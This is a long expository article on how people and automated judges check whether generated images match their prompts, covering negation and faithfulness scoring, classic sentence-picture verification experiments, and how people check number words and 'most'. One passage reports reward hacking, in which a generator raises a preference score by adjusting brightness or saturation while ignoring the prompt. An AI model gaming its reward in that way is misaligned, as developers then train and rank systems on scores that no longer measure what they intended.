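# How people and AI models check whether an image or video matches a description

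## What it means to check a picture against a sentence

Checking a picture against a sentence means deciding whether the sentence is true of the picture. Psychologists have studied how people do this since the 1960s, mostly by timing how long they take to judge short sentences about simple drawings. The task gained a practical use in the 2020s because programs now generate far more images and videos from users' written descriptions, called prompts, than people could look through. Developers rely on other programs to check whether the results match the prompts.

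### One prompt, several checks

Take the prompt "two red cups left of a plate, with no spoon". An image fits it only if all of these hold:

- presence: the image contains cups and a plate;
- number: there are two cups;
- attribute: both cups are red;
- relation: the cups are to the left of the plate;
- absence: there is no spoon.

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a set of test prompts for image generators, counts such requirements in "atoms". "Three pink pigs" has three atoms, and words like "a" and "and" add none. The example has five (two, red, cups, left of, plate), plus the ban on the spoon, but GenEval 2's templates have no place for a ban. Real requests can be much longer. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 310 difficult prompts from Arena, a public site where people enter prompts and vote on the resulting images. These prompts average about 430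 words, and each breaks down into about 30 yes/no questions.

Even the short example requires the checker to make decisions. A picture of three cups also contains two cups, so the checker has to decide whether "two" means exactly two. The colour has to belong to the right object, so white cups beside a red plate don't match. "Left" could mean the viewer's left or the left of something in the scene. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026), a survey of how generators fail at such prompts, assumes the viewer's left unless the prompt specifies otherwise. Some checks also depend on others, since the colour of the cups can be checked only if there are cups.

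An image can satisfy a negative requirement by accident, as Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) point out in *NegT2IBench*, a test built around negation. Cups rarely fly, so an image will usually satisfy "a cup that is not flying" even if the generator ignored the word "not". An image with no bench at all would also satisfy "a non-wooden bench" unless the checker first checks that there is a bench. The spoon in the example is a better test than the flying cup because spoons often do lie beside cups and plates. But a spoon could be hidden behind the plate, and Vatsa and colleagues warn that automatic checkers can confuse hidden objects with absent ones.

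### Faithfulness, visual quality and liking

Faithfulness is the degree to which an image or video shows everything its description requires and nothing the description rules out. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave an early working definition, under which an image is faithful to the extent that questions answerable from the text get the same answers from the image.

The degree to which an image matches a description can be scored in two ways. Suppose an image gets the cups and the plate right but wrongly puts a spoon on the plate. It could be credited with meeting most of the requirements, or it could be counted as a failure. Elfatairy and colleagues record both the share of correct elements and a strict pass or fail. Generators score much lower on the strict measure because small failure rates compound. Vatsa and colleagues illustrate this with a generator that handles number, position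 and absence correctly 70% of the time each. If the three were independent, all would be right in about 34% of images, but in their example interference between them lowers the figure to about 20%. Kamath and colleagues found a similar pattern when people labelled images from eight generators. The best generator did well on many individual elements but satisfied the whole prompt only 35.8% of the time.

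A prompt also leaves many details open. The example does not mention forks, so an image with a fork beside the plate is still faithful. Unstated wishes are harder to judge. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) contrast a request for a country road in an Impressionist style, where adding a woman or some flowers is a fair creative choice, with a request for a minimalist image, where extra objects spoil the result. They used an AI classifier to sort prompts into strict, neutral and open ones. On 400 prompts that two of them labelled blind, the human and classifier labels agreed 77.8% of the time, so it is somewhat unclear what a prompt forbids, even to people who have thought about it.

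Visual quality, meaning whether the image is sharp, well formed and free of defects, is a separate property. Two slightly smudged red cups may pass the example prompt, but two flawless blue ones fail. Raters easily confuse the two properties. In a study of an older test, Kamath and colleagues asked people whether each image matched its prompt and also asked about its quality. They did not need the answers about quality, but included the question to help raters keep the two apart. Generators that do well on one property often do poorly on the other. In *DynT2I-Eval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used automatic scorers to rank twelve generators separately on alignment with the prompt, perceptual quality and aesthetics, and instructed the alignment scorer to ignore beauty. The generator FLUX.2-klein-9B came first for alignment, fourth for perceptual quality and ninth for aesthetics.

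Overall liking includes both properties and others too. In a preference vote, a person chooses the best of two or more outputs, judging each as a whole. For example, under the instructions reproduced in *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026), annotators consider correct objects and attributes, realism, artistic appeal and "overall attractiveness", then give a single ranking of three images. Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) observe in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* that such a ranking does not separate the factors behind it.

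It is not clear how much people's liking for an image depends on its faithfulness to the prompt. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025), more than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images on six attributes and overall. The overall rating correlated strongly with every attribute except whether the image contained the requested objects. The attributes that did correlate included the correct placement of objects, which is also part of faithfulness, so the raters may still have cared about the prompt. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) reports that annotators consistently favoured the more faithful of two good images, but its evidence is thinner, consisting of a handful of example pairs and a correlation between automatic scores. Faithfulness also doesn't settle which image is better.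 *DesignTaste* (2026) notes that several graphic designs can meet the same brief and differ a good deal in how well they work.

### The laboratory task

Psychologists call their version of the task sentence-picture verification. A participant sees a sentence and a picture and presses one key for "true" or another for "false". In a well-known form that Clark and Chase published in 1972, the picture is a star and a plus sign, one above the other. Psychology Software Tools still offers this form to laboratories as a ready-made experiment.

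Researchers record errors and response time, which runs from when the material appears to when the person presses a key. They need both measures because people can answer faster but make more mistakes, and they usually compare times only for correct answers. For example, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Negative Sentences*, removed wrong answers and unusually slow ones (above about 6.7 seconds) before analysing the times in their main experiment. Their participants answered correctly on 96% of trials with affirmative sentences and 88% with negative ones. Cheng and Huang, using the same kind of task, attributed most errors to the negation and few to the mismatch between sentence and picture.

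In each trial, it matters whether the sentence is true of the picture and whether it is affirmative or negative (its polarity). Combining these two properties gives four cases. Two pictures and two sentences are enough to produce all four, as the materials of the 2021 experiment show.

| Case | Sentence | Picture | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True affirmative | The apple is peeled | Peeled apple, unpeeled banana | True |
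| False affirmative | The apple is peeled | Unpeeled apple, peeled banana | False |
| True negative | The apple isn't peeled | Unpeeled apple, peeled banana | True |
| False negative | The apple isn't peeled | Peeled apple, unpeeled banana | False |

Here a false negative is a negative sentence that is false of its picture, so a participant who answers "false" is correct. These names have different meanings in medicine, where a false negative is a test that missed a disease.

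The four cases are worth keeping apart because truth and polarity interact, which a single average for negative sentences would hide. False affirmatives usually take longer to check than true ones, but *To predict or not to predict* (Spychalska, Haase and Werning, 2025) says in its summary of the literature that true negatives typically take longer than false ones.

The same cases come up in checking generated images. If the prompt includes "no spoon" and a spoon appears, the checker has to judge a negative statement that is false. The checker can avoid the negative wording by asking "Is there a spoon?" and counting "no" as a match. Elfatairy and colleagues did this with their human annotators, asking whether the bench was wooden when the prompt called for a non-wooden one.

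### Generators, vision-language models, judges and reward models

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a prompt into an image. Developers train it on very large collections of captioned images so that it produces the kinds of picture that tend to go with given words. Captions rarely mention what a photograph lacks, which Vatsa and colleagues offer as one reason why generators handle "no" and "without" badly. Each run is partly random, so the same prompt gives different images, and a fair test needs several images per prompt. Elfatairy and colleagues used four. Text-to-video generators turn prompts into videos.

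A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. Given a photograph and the question "Is there a spoon?", it can reply "yes" or "no". Parthasarathy and colleagues describe two ways to build one. Developers can train a single model from scratch on mixed text and images, or they can add an adapter to an existing language model. The adapter converts an image into a form the language model can process. Vision-language models sometimes report objects that are not in the picture, which is a problem when they are used to check a picture against a sentence.

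A judge is any automatic system that scores how well an image or video matches a description. Some judges compute a similarity between the image and the text as a whole, and others find objects with a detector and compare their positions. Many recent judges use a vision-language model to answer questions about the image or video. A single question about the entire description gives a whole-prompt score, while many yes/no questions about one detail each give a checklist score. For the cups, the whole-prompt question would be whether the image shows "two red cups left of a plate, with no spoon", and the checklist would have separate questions about the cups, their number, their colour and so on.

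A reward model scores outputs, and developers use its scores to train or rank generators. A preference-based reward model learns from people's votes to score the image they chose above the one they passed over. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists how developers use these scores in image generation: they filter training data with them, adjust the generator to raise them, produce several images and keep the one with the highest score, and report the scores as results. A judge can also be a reward model. For example, a checklist judge becomes one when someone trains a generator on its score, as Ban and colleagues did in *Arena-T2I Hard*.

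### Why a judge's errors spread

Developers act on these scores. Papers that introduce a new generator commonly report a gain of two or three points on an automatic test, and an inaccurate judge's error can be much larger than that. Kamath and colleagues found that the judge in GenEval, a popular test from 2023, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image a score of 75.4%, while people scored the same images at 93.1%.

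An error in a training signal changes the generator itself, while an error in a ranking only misinforms its readers. During training, the generator produces a batch of images for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes images like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward model ignores spoons, images with and without a spoon score alike, and training does nothing to discourage spoons. If the people whose votes trained the reward model liked a fully laid table, training would even encourage spoons.

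In their work on combining rewards, Ban and colleagues describe preference scores as largely insensitive to whether an image includes every requested object. They added one set of checks for what should be present and another for what should not. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes how a generator can raise a single preference score by adjusting brightness, contrast or saturation while ignoring the specifics of the prompt. Researchers call it reward hacking when a generator's score rises without improving what the score was meant to measure. This probably reflects voters' own taste, since people prefer colourful images, according to *Guidance Matters* (2026), and scores trained on their choices tend to favour bright colours.

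### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Timed experiments show which sentences take people longer to check or lead to more errors, and the pattern across the four cases gives clues to the mental steps involved. These experiments use short sentences and simple pictures, so their results may not apply to a 430-word prompt.

Analyzing a scoring rule can reveal some of its faults without testing it on any images. If the rule counts every "yes" as a success and the description says there is no spoon, the question "Is there a spoon?" will reward an image that has one, however well the vision-language model sees. Analysis alone cannot show how often this fault matters in practice.

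Comparisons with human labels show how closely a judge agrees with people on a given set of images. Elfatairy and colleagues collected three labels for each of 600 images from a pool of 36 annotators. The annotators sometimes disagreed, so a perfect match with "the human answer" is a doubtful goal. Agreement also depends on which generators made the images. GenEval's judge agreed with people on 83% of images when the test came out, and the large gap between its judgments and theirs appeared only with later generators.

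Arena collects millions of preference votes from users who wrote the prompts themselves. These votes show which image people prefer, but not why. Training a generator on a score can reveal what the score leaves out, because the generator learns to produce whatever scores well. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues trained the same starting generator separately on different rewards and then measured each version on all of them, so they could attribute the differences to the reward. Each run tests only one generator and one training recipe, and a different combination might exploit a different weakness.

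## Timed experiments on negative sentences

People take longer to check "the star isn't above the plus" than "the star is above the plus", which is unsurprising because the negative sentence has an extra word. They also answer "true" faster than "false" to affirmative sentences but often not to negative ones, which is harder to explain. Psychologists call this the truth-by-polarity interaction, because the effect of a sentence's truth on response time depends on its polarity (whether it is affirmative or negative).

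### Clark and Chase's four stages

Clark and Chase offered a detailed explanation in *On the process of comparing sentences against pictures* (1972). Their eight sentences put either the star or the plus first, used "above" or "below", and contained "is" or "isn't". Each sentence was true of one arrangement of the symbols and false of the other. In the paper's abstract, reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, Clark and Chase divide the task into four successive stages: the person encodes the sentence, encodes the picture, compares the two codes and responds. In their account, the response time is the sum of the four stages' times.

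The comparison works only if the sentence and the picture are in the same format. *The process of verifying affirmative and negative sentences against pictures* (Cheng and Huang, 1980) describes that format as a core statement, such as "star above plus", inside an affirmative or negative marker. A picture's marker is always affirmative. The person compares the cores first and then the markers, while keeping a provisional answer that Clark and Chase called the truth index. It starts at "true", and every mismatch reverses it, which takes extra time.

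Suppose the picture shows the star above the plus:

- "The star is above the plus." The cores match and so do the markers. The index stays at "true".
- "The plus is above the star." The cores differ, so the index switches to "false". The markers match.
- "The star isn't above the plus." The cores match, but the markers differ, so the index switches to "false".
- "The plus isn't above the star." The cores differ, so the index switches to "false". The markers differ too, so it switches back to "true".

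The last sentence, the true negative, is slowest because the person reaches "true" only after two reversals. The false affirmative and the false negative each take one reversal, but Clark and Chase also assumed that a negative sentence takes longer to encode, which makes the false negative slower.

Because the stages add up, subtraction gives the cost of each complication. Tversky (1975), in *Pictorial Encoding of Sentences in Sentence-Picture Comparison*, ran a Hebrew version with a stick and a ball in place of the star and the plus. Eight students saw each sentence beside its picture, with instructions to read the sentence first. Another eight saw the sentence for five seconds, then nothing for five seconds, and then the picture. These are their average times for correct answers, in milliseconds:

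| Presentation | True affirmative | False affirmative | False negative | True negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence and picture together | 1,564 | 1,833 | 2,542 | 2,733 |
| Picture after a delay | 727 | 884 | 869 | 753 |

In the top row, negative sentences took an average of 938 milliseconds longer than affirmative ones, a difference psychologists call the negation time. Sentences whose core did not fit the picture (the false affirmatives and the true negatives) took 230 milliseconds longer than those whose core did, and this difference is called the falsification time. Adding these times where they apply to a base of 1,584 milliseconds gives 1,584 for true affirmatives, 1,814 for false affirmatives, 2,522 for false negatives and 2,752 for true negatives. Each is within 20 milliseconds of the observed average, but a poor fit was unlikely with three adjustable numbers and only four averages.

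### Carpenter and Just's count of comparisons

In 1975, Carpenter and Just proposed a simpler model, in which all the differences in response time come from the number of times a person compares a part of the sentence with the corresponding part of the picture. Each comparison takes the same time. The person starts with the core of the sentence and works outwards. On finding a mismatch, the person marks that part as settled and starts again from the core. A settled part counts as a match from then on.

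A negative sentence has one more layer than an affirmative one. *Individual Differences in the Verification of Sentence-Picture Relationships* (MacLeod, Hunt and Mathews, 1978) uses Carpenter and Just's notation, in which "the plus is not above the star" has a core, an affirmative marker around the core and a negative marker around both. The picture counts as affirmative, so of the two markers, only the negative one fails to match it. Whenever a comparison finds a mismatch, the person goes back to the start.

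| Case | Comparisons in order | Total | In the model's notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True affirmative | core, affirmative | 2 | k |
| False affirmative | core (mismatch); core, affirmative | 3 | k + 1 |
| False negative | core, affirmative, negative (mismatch); core, affirmative, negative | 6 | k + 4 |
| True negative | core (mismatch); core, affirmative, negative (mismatch); core, affirmative, negative | 7 | k + 5 |

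Here k covers everything a true affirmative requires. An odd number of passes gives the answer "true", and an even number gives "false". The true negative takes three passes, so the answer is "true".

A mismatch takes longer to process the further out it lies, because the person has to repeat the comparisons for everything inside it. A mismatch in the core adds one comparison, while a negation adds four. Negation time should therefore be about four times falsification time, and in Tversky's top row the ratio is 4.1. A single time of roughly 230 milliseconds per comparison replaces Clark and Chase's separate times for negation and falsification.

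The ratio of negation time to falsification time varies more in other studies. Cheng and Huang put the usual figure at about four to one when people read the sentence first and about two to one when they see the picture first. Carpenter and Just explained the difference by proposing that the negation covers less of the sentence when the picture comes first, which would reduce negation time. But other researchers noticed that falsification time had increased while negation time had stayed about the same. In Cheng and Huang's first experiment, Taiwanese students checked Chinese sentences such as "The figure on the right isn't a triangle". With clearly drawn figures, the negation added about 254 milliseconds. The mismatch added 199 milliseconds to affirmative sentences and 120 to negative ones, so the ratio was well under two to one even though the students read the sentence first. The order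 of the four cases is more consistent across languages and materials than the exact count.

### Two-step and one-step checking

In both models, the person first tests the affirmative form of the sentence ("is the star above the plus?"), then reverses the answer if the sentence is negative. Some automatic judges avoid the reversal by counting a "no" read from the image as correct if the description also implies "no".

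Someone who reads "the star isn't above the plus" can also work out that the plus must be on top, and then look for a plus on top. In this one-step checking, the person resolves the negation before starting the comparison. A true negative then matches what the person is looking for, so it should be faster to check than a false negative, just as true affirmatives are faster to check than false ones.

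Which of the two negative cases people answer faster therefore suggests which method they use. They are probably reversing an answer if false negatives are faster, and looking directly for what the sentence describes if true negatives are faster. Many experiments find no clear difference, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a mixture of the two methods. Response times are only indirect evidence of the steps people take, but they have been useful because several changes to the task predictably affect which case is faster.

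#### Time to prepare

When students had ten seconds between the start of the sentence and the picture, the word "not" no longer affected how quickly they answered (bottom row of Tversky's table). "True" answers were 137 milliseconds faster than "false" ones for both affirmative and negative sentences, and no other difference was reliable. When Tversky asked afterwards how they had done the task, most of the students said they had imagined which figure would appear in each position.

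The times in this row are shorter overall partly because they exclude reading time, so the drop from about 2,170 to 810 milliseconds doesn't mean that the delay made the whole task easier. The change in pattern is more important. It comes from a small sample, with only eight students in each condition, although the effects in the top row were very large.

#### Differences between people

When people are free to choose, they differ in how much they prepare before seeing the picture. MacLeod and colleagues tested 70 undergraduates at the University of Washington with the star and the plus. The students read each sentence for as long as they liked, then pressed a key and saw the picture half a second later, so the computer could time reading and checking separately.

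On average, the students took 773 milliseconds to check true affirmatives, 972 for false affirmatives, 1,172 for true negatives and 1,195 for false negatives. Carpenter and Just's model accounted for 89% of the variation across the four cases, but it wrongly predicted that true negatives would take longer than false ones. MacLeod and colleagues suspected that the average combined students who checked in different ways, so they compared each student's times with the model separately. The times of 43 students fit the model closely, those of 16 did not fit it at all, and those of 11 were in between. For the 16, checking time depended only on whether the sentence was true. They were no slower after sentences with "not" than without it, or with "below" instead of "above".

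Sorting students by the pattern of their checking times guarantees that the groups will differ in that pattern. MacLeod and colleagues therefore looked for differences that the sorting had not built in:

| Measure | 43 students who fit the model | 16 students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading time (ms) | 1,652 | 2,579 |
| Average checking time (ms) | 1,210 | 651 |
| Verbal test score | 53 | 56 |
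| Spatial test score | 49 | 60 |

The 16 spent almost a second longer on the sentence than the 43 did, then checked the picture in about half the time, as one would expect if they used the reading time to form an image of what they should see. They were still slower overall, taking about 3.2 seconds to read and check, compared with 2.9 seconds for the 43.

Scores from a college entrance test taken at least two years earlier were available for 39 of these 59 students. Students who scored below 55 on the spatial part almost never used the pictorial method, while above that score it was about as common as the verbal one. The scores also help test whether students in the pictorial group had simply reworded "isn't above" as "is below" without imagining anything, which would produce the same checking times. With the other ability held constant, faster checking among these 16 students was associated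 with higher spatial ability but hardly with verbal ability. Among the 43 in the verbal group, the reverse was true. This makes mental pictures more likely than rewording, though only 12 of the 16 had scores to analyse.

#### One alternative or many

To check a negative sentence in one step, a person has to know what to look for. If the sentence is "The door is not closed", they can look for an open door. But "The coat is not red" allows every other colour, so they have no single image to prepare and may find it easier to test for red and reverse the answer. A request for a non-wooden bench is difficult for the same reason.

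Wang and colleagues review several experiments that support this. In one, by Mayo, Schul and Burnstein, people judged whether statements were consistent with one another. They appeared to use the affirmative core only when the negation left several possibilities open. Kroll and Corrigan tested the idea in 1981 with the star and the plus. When one symbol is always above the other, "not above" can only mean "below". They added some trials in which the symbols appeared side by side, so "not above" could also mean "beside", and fewer participants used one-step checking. The wording of the sentences stayed the same, so the change must have come from what people expected in the next picture.

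#### The question in the background

Wang and colleagues also tested the influence of the question a sentence seems to answer. Their pictures paired opposites, such as a peeled apple and an unpeeled banana, so a negation always left only one alternative.

The first experiment was a baseline with no question and used data from 31 people. Negative sentences took longer than affirmative ones, and "false" answers took longer than "true" ones, but the two effects did not reliably interact. Most participants seemed to check in one step, as expected given the clear opposites.

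In the main experiment, 57 people (after exclusions) saw a question for 1.5 seconds, then a picture with an answer beside it to check. Half the trials used a yes/no question such as "Is the apple peeled?", with the answer "It is" or "It isn't". The other half used "Which one is peeled?" or "Which one isn't peeled?", with the answer "The apple". Answering "It isn't" to the yes/no question means the same as answering "The apple" to "Which one isn't peeled?". But the yes/no question raises the possibility that the apple is peeled, while "Which one isn't peeled?" presupposes that something isn't.

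The pattern of response times depended on the type of question. After "which one" questions, "false" answers were slower for both affirmative and negative statements, which fits one-step checking. After yes/no questions, false affirmatives took nearly a fifth longer than true ones, but true and false negatives did not differ significantly (2,704 and 2,658 milliseconds). The experiment therefore did not reproduce the classic result, in which true negatives are clearly slowest. Wang and colleagues take the similar times for negatives as a sign that some participants sometimes used two steps.

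They then grouped participants by their times after yes/no questions. Of the 57 people, 34 showed the truth-by-polarity interaction after yes/no questions but not after "which one" questions, although the two kinds of question were mixed within one session. People therefore do not seem to stick to one method, even if spatial ability inclines some towards a particular one.

Part of the effect may also come from when participants saw the negation. In "Which one isn't peeled?", it appeared a second and a half before the picture, whereas with "Is the apple peeled?" it appeared only in the answer, alongside the picture. The "which one" questions thus gave participants some time to prepare, as Tversky's delay did. Showing both groups the negation at the same moment would separate the two explanations.

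### Mistakes and what they add

Times for correct answers exclude the trials that people got wrong. Cheng and Huang examined these errors in an experiment in which 30 students checked sentences such as "These dots aren't red" against pictures of coloured dots. In blocks that mixed all four cases, the error rates were 2.9% for true affirmatives, 4.5% for false affirmatives, 11.0% for false negatives and 14.5% for true negatives. On average, a negation added about nine percentage points, while a mismatch between the core and the picture added about two and a half, which was not statistically reliable. Automatic judges are also less accurate on negatively worded questions, though not necessarily for the same reasons.

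The 70 students in MacLeod and colleagues' experiment made more errors on the kinds of sentences they were slower to judge, from 7.0% on true affirmatives to 13.2% on true negatives. This suggests they weren't slower on those sentences simply because they were taking more care.

In Wang and colleagues' baseline experiment, the truth-by-polarity interaction appeared reliably in accuracy but not in response times. People made more errors on true negative sentences than on false ones, so they may still have done some two-step checking, even with clear opposites such as peeled and unpeeled.

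Cheng and Huang also used blocks in which the sentences were all affirmative or all negative. If people know that every sentence will contain "not", they can compare the rest of the sentence with the picture and always give the opposite answer. Under both Clark and Chase's model and Carpenter and Just's, this should have shortened the negation time without changing the falsification time. Instead, the falsification time fell and the negation time hardly changed, although errors on negative sentences dropped to 7.1% and 9.2%.

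Cheng and Huang concluded that the effects of a mismatched core and of negation come from different processes, not from repeating one operation. In their view, a mismatched core slows people down because the sentence has prepared them to see something else, while negation takes time and causes errors because people have to hold back the answer the core suggests. This would explain why practice with a steady run of negatives improves accuracy without making the reversal much faster. It also means the count of k to k + 5 can fit the averages quite well without describing what people do.

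### Why the affirmative core comes to mind

In two-step checking, people first consider what the sentence denies. Cheng and Huang found possible evidence of this in a task that needed no true/false answer. Twenty-five students read "These dots are red" or "These dots aren't red" and then named the colour of some dots aloud. After "are red", they named red dots in 637 milliseconds and dots of other colours in 716. After "aren't red", the times were 638 and 721. Being told that the dots weren't red prepared the students for red dots just as well as being told that they were. But the students also had to remember the colour word from the sentence and write it down later, so the word "red" alone could have produced the effect.

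Researchers have offered two broader explanations for why the core comes to mind.

According to the structural explanation, people build the meaning of a negative sentence from its parts, first representing what is being denied and then rejecting it. Clark and Chase, and Carpenter and Just, treated these representations as abstract statements. Kaup and colleagues think of them more as mental simulations, in which the reader of "the dots are not red" imagines red dots and then discards them. Supporters cite the two-step pattern itself and experiments in which people respond to a probe (a test item shown after a sentence), look at pictures while listening, or move a computer mouse towards an answer. In many of these experiments, the denied situation seems to be active in people's minds.

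Tian and Breheny, who worked with Wang on the 2021 experiments, put more weight on context. A listener tries to understand what a sentence means and why someone would say it. People mostly say "the banana isn't peeled" when somebody might think that it is. Without context, a negative sentence therefore suggests that somebody might believe the affirmative version, so the listener thinks of it. If the context supplies another reason for the sentence, such as the question "Which one isn't peeled?", the affirmative version should matter less.

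The main evidence for this view is that the core becomes less active when the context changes. Tian and Breheny had already found this in experiments with probes and eye movements, and the 34 people who changed their pattern with the question are another example. Nieuwland and Kuperberg's study of brain responses also supports this view. When they used sentences in which negation sounds natural, such as "With proper equipment, scuba diving is not dangerous", true negatives no longer showed signs of extra difficulty.

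Supporters of the structural account can explain results like these in two ways. People may imagine and reject the denied situation too early for a later measurement to detect, or they may use a special strategy, such as turning the negative sentence into an affirmative one. These explanations are harder to apply to Wang and colleagues' experiment, where the picture appeared together with the answer and the same people used both methods in one session. They could still apply to some extent, though, because the negation came earlier in the "which one" questions.

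Context may also make true negative sentences easier to process by helping readers predict how they will end. Rück, Dudschig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks*, tested this with pictures of two shapes and sentences such as "The circle is not white". When the shapes differed only in colour, the sentence was very likely to be about colour. When they also differed in size or pattern, the last word was harder to guess. A separate group of 82 people completed unfinished sentences to measure how predictable each ending was. For true negatives in the most predictable pictures, 83.5% of them gave the word later used in the experiment, compared with 9% and 32.5% in two less predictable sets.

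Even with predictable endings, people responded faster to true affirmatives than to false ones, while truth made no clear difference to negatives. The result counts against predictability as the general cause of this interaction between truth and negation. It counts less against Tian and Breheny's view, because people can guess the last word of a sentence without knowing why somebody would say it. Using shapes also ruled out a simpler explanation based on familiar word pairs. "Zebras are not stripy" might be easy to reject because "zebra" and "stripy" so often go together, but most people don't associate circles with white in this way.

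It seems to me that neither explanation has won outright, so far as these experiments go.

The contextual account better explains why the same person checks differently after different questions, while the structural account readily explains why people think of the denied situation in so many kinds of task. On either account, someone who reads a requirement such as "no spoon" without context is likely to think of a spoon first.

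### Does the task measure understanding?

Tanenhaus, Carroll and Bever (1976), in *Sentence-picture verification models as theories of sentence comprehension*, objected that models like Carpenter and Just's explain much less than they appear to. In their view, the codes that people supposedly compare are made for the task. People must derive these codes from a more general understanding of the sentence, and the models don't explain how. The critics concluded that the models at best describe how people check a sentence they have already understood.

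If a delay, a few unusual pictures or a different question can change how people check a negative sentence, researchers cannot infer a single, fixed way of understanding "not" directly from the order of response times.

Rück and colleagues reply with evidence that the truth-by-polarity interaction occurs even when people are not asked whether a sentence is true. In an experiment by Kaup and colleagues, participants read a sentence such as "The star is not above the plus", saw a picture and said whether the sentence had mentioned both of the objects shown. On the trials of interest the answer was always "yes", however the objects were arranged. Participants still answered faster after false negatives than after true negatives. The fit between the picture and the affirmative core apparently affected them even though they had no reason to check it. But they were still comparing a sentence with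 a picture, so the experiment does not show that the interaction occurs in ordinary reading.

The N400 is a change in the brain's electrical activity that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is usually larger when the word is harder to fit with what came before. Many researchers link it to understanding rather than to the later decision about an answer. In 1983, Fischler and colleagues found that it was larger for the true sentence "A sparrow is not a vehicle" than for the false sentence "A sparrow is not a bird". At that early point, the response depended on whether the sentence would be true without "not", rather than on whether the whole sentence was true.

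Rück and colleagues caution that "sparrow" and "bird" are closely associated words, which alone could make the response smaller. They also point out a circularity in the research. Some researchers assume that readers take in a negation at once and test whether the N400 reflects it, while others use the N400 to test whether readers take it in at once. Rück and colleagues avoided word associations by using shapes, but their participants gave true/false answers, and the experiment measured only responses, not brain activity. So the pattern appears without a true/false question and without familiar word pairs, but not both in the same experiment.

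Tanenhaus, Carroll and Bever's objection matters most for theories of how people understand language. It is less of a problem for research on checking, because a person who compares an image with its description has usually understood the description before looking.

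## Experiments on numbers and quantifiers

A negation changes what a person does with an answer read from a picture. A number word or a quantifier (a word such as "all", "some" or "most") also changes how much of the picture the person has to examine. A person can check "the apple is peeled" by looking at one apple, but has to look at more than one to check "most of the apples in the crate are peeled".

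### Three ways to get a number from a picture

People recognise up to about four objects at a glance, an ability psychologists call subitizing. In *Why are small and large numbers enumerated differently?* (1994), Trick and Pylyshyn reviewed experiments in which people named the number of objects in a display as fast as they could. Each extra object added roughly 40 to 100 milliseconds to the response time up to about four objects, and 250 to 350 milliseconds beyond that, where people had to count. Subitizing still takes some attention. *Modulating Attentional Load Affects Numerosity Estimation* reports that people tended to overestimate displays of two objects only when they also had a demanding second task.

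Counting is exact as long as people keep track of which objects they have already counted. When there are too many objects or too little time, they estimate. Many psychologists attribute these estimates to an approximate number system, which human infants and many animals also have. Its errors grow with the number, so how well people can compare two quantities depends on their ratio. According to *The Meaning of ‘Most’* (Pietroski, Lidz and colleagues, 2009), six-month-olds need a ratio of about 1:2 to tell two quantities apart, while adults can manage 7:8.

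In the usual model, a display of *n* objects produces an estimate that varies from one occasion to the next around *n*, with a standard deviation of *w* × *n*. The constant *w*, called the Weber fraction, measures how imprecise a person's estimates are. To decide which of two sets is larger, the person in effect subtracts one estimate from the other and goes wrong when the result falls on the wrong side of zero. This happens at the following rate:

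error rate = ½ erfc( |n₁ − n₂| / (√2 · w · √(n₁² + n₂²)) )

Here erfc, the complementary error function, gives the area in the tails of a bell curve. Suppose *w* is 0.15 and the sets contain 12 and 10 objects. The two estimates have standard deviations of 1.8 and 1.5, so their difference has a standard deviation of about 2.3. The true difference of 2 is 0.85 standard deviations above zero, and the person picks the wrong set about 20% of the time. With 20 and 10 objects, the true difference is about three standard deviations above zero, and the error rate falls to roughly one in 700. The error rate for 120 and 100 objects is the same as for 12 and 10.

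A *w* of 0.15 is realistic for an adult, but measurements vary widely. The adults tested in *On the functional independence of numerical acuity and visual working memory* averaged 0.20. In *Comparing Numerical Comparison Tasks*, Guillaume and Van Rinsveld (2018) examined 68 studies and found values for young adults from below 0.10 to above 0.60. Because the range was so wide, they questioned how well the measure suits research.

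One reason for the variation may be that other visual features affect people's judgments of number. Gebuis and Reynvoet (2012), in *The Role of Visual Information in Numerosity Estimation*, showed 29 people between 12 and 44 dots for 300 milliseconds and asked how many there were. They designed the displays so that people could not work out the number from the dots' total area, their density or the size of the region they covered. People still gave higher numbers when the dots were smaller, less crowded or spread over a wider region, by up to about three dots on average. Gebuis and Reynvoet concluded that people estimate number by weighing such visual cues, and doubted that a separate system for judging number exists. The formula can still describe how accuracy changes with the ratio, however people produce their estimates.

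### How people check "most"

On the standard account, "most of the dots are blue" is true exactly when more than half of them are. In *On the grammar and processing of proportional quantifiers*, Hackl (2009) tested whether people check "most" and "more than half" in the same way. Twenty students heard a sentence with one of these expressions and saw the outlines of 10 to 12 dots. Each press of the space bar revealed the colours of two or three dots and covered the previous ones. The students could never determine the correct answer from the first four screens.

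Accuracy and total time were similar for the sentences with "most" and "more than half", but students moved from screen to screen faster with "most". Hackl proposed that "most" leads people to track which colour is ahead and by how much, while "more than half" requires them to work out half the total, which is awkward when the dots appear a few at a time.

In *Quantifiers and verification strategies*, Talmina, Kochari and Szymanik repeated the experiment online with 35 participants and scattered dots. People were again faster with "most", this time in total time as well. The researchers also gave the target colour a clear lead on the fourth screen, which should have helped people who were tracking the lead, but the advantage of "most" was no larger there than on other screens. Some people spent over three seconds on the first screen, where only outlines were visible, presumably to count the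 dots, while others moved on after half a second.

#### Pairing off

A person can check whether "most" applies without using numbers. If they pair every blue dot with a yellow one and some yellow dots are left over, most of the dots are yellow. Pietroski and colleagues thought this was a natural way to understand the word, since people can use "most" when they have no time to count, and some children seem to understand it before they have exact number concepts.

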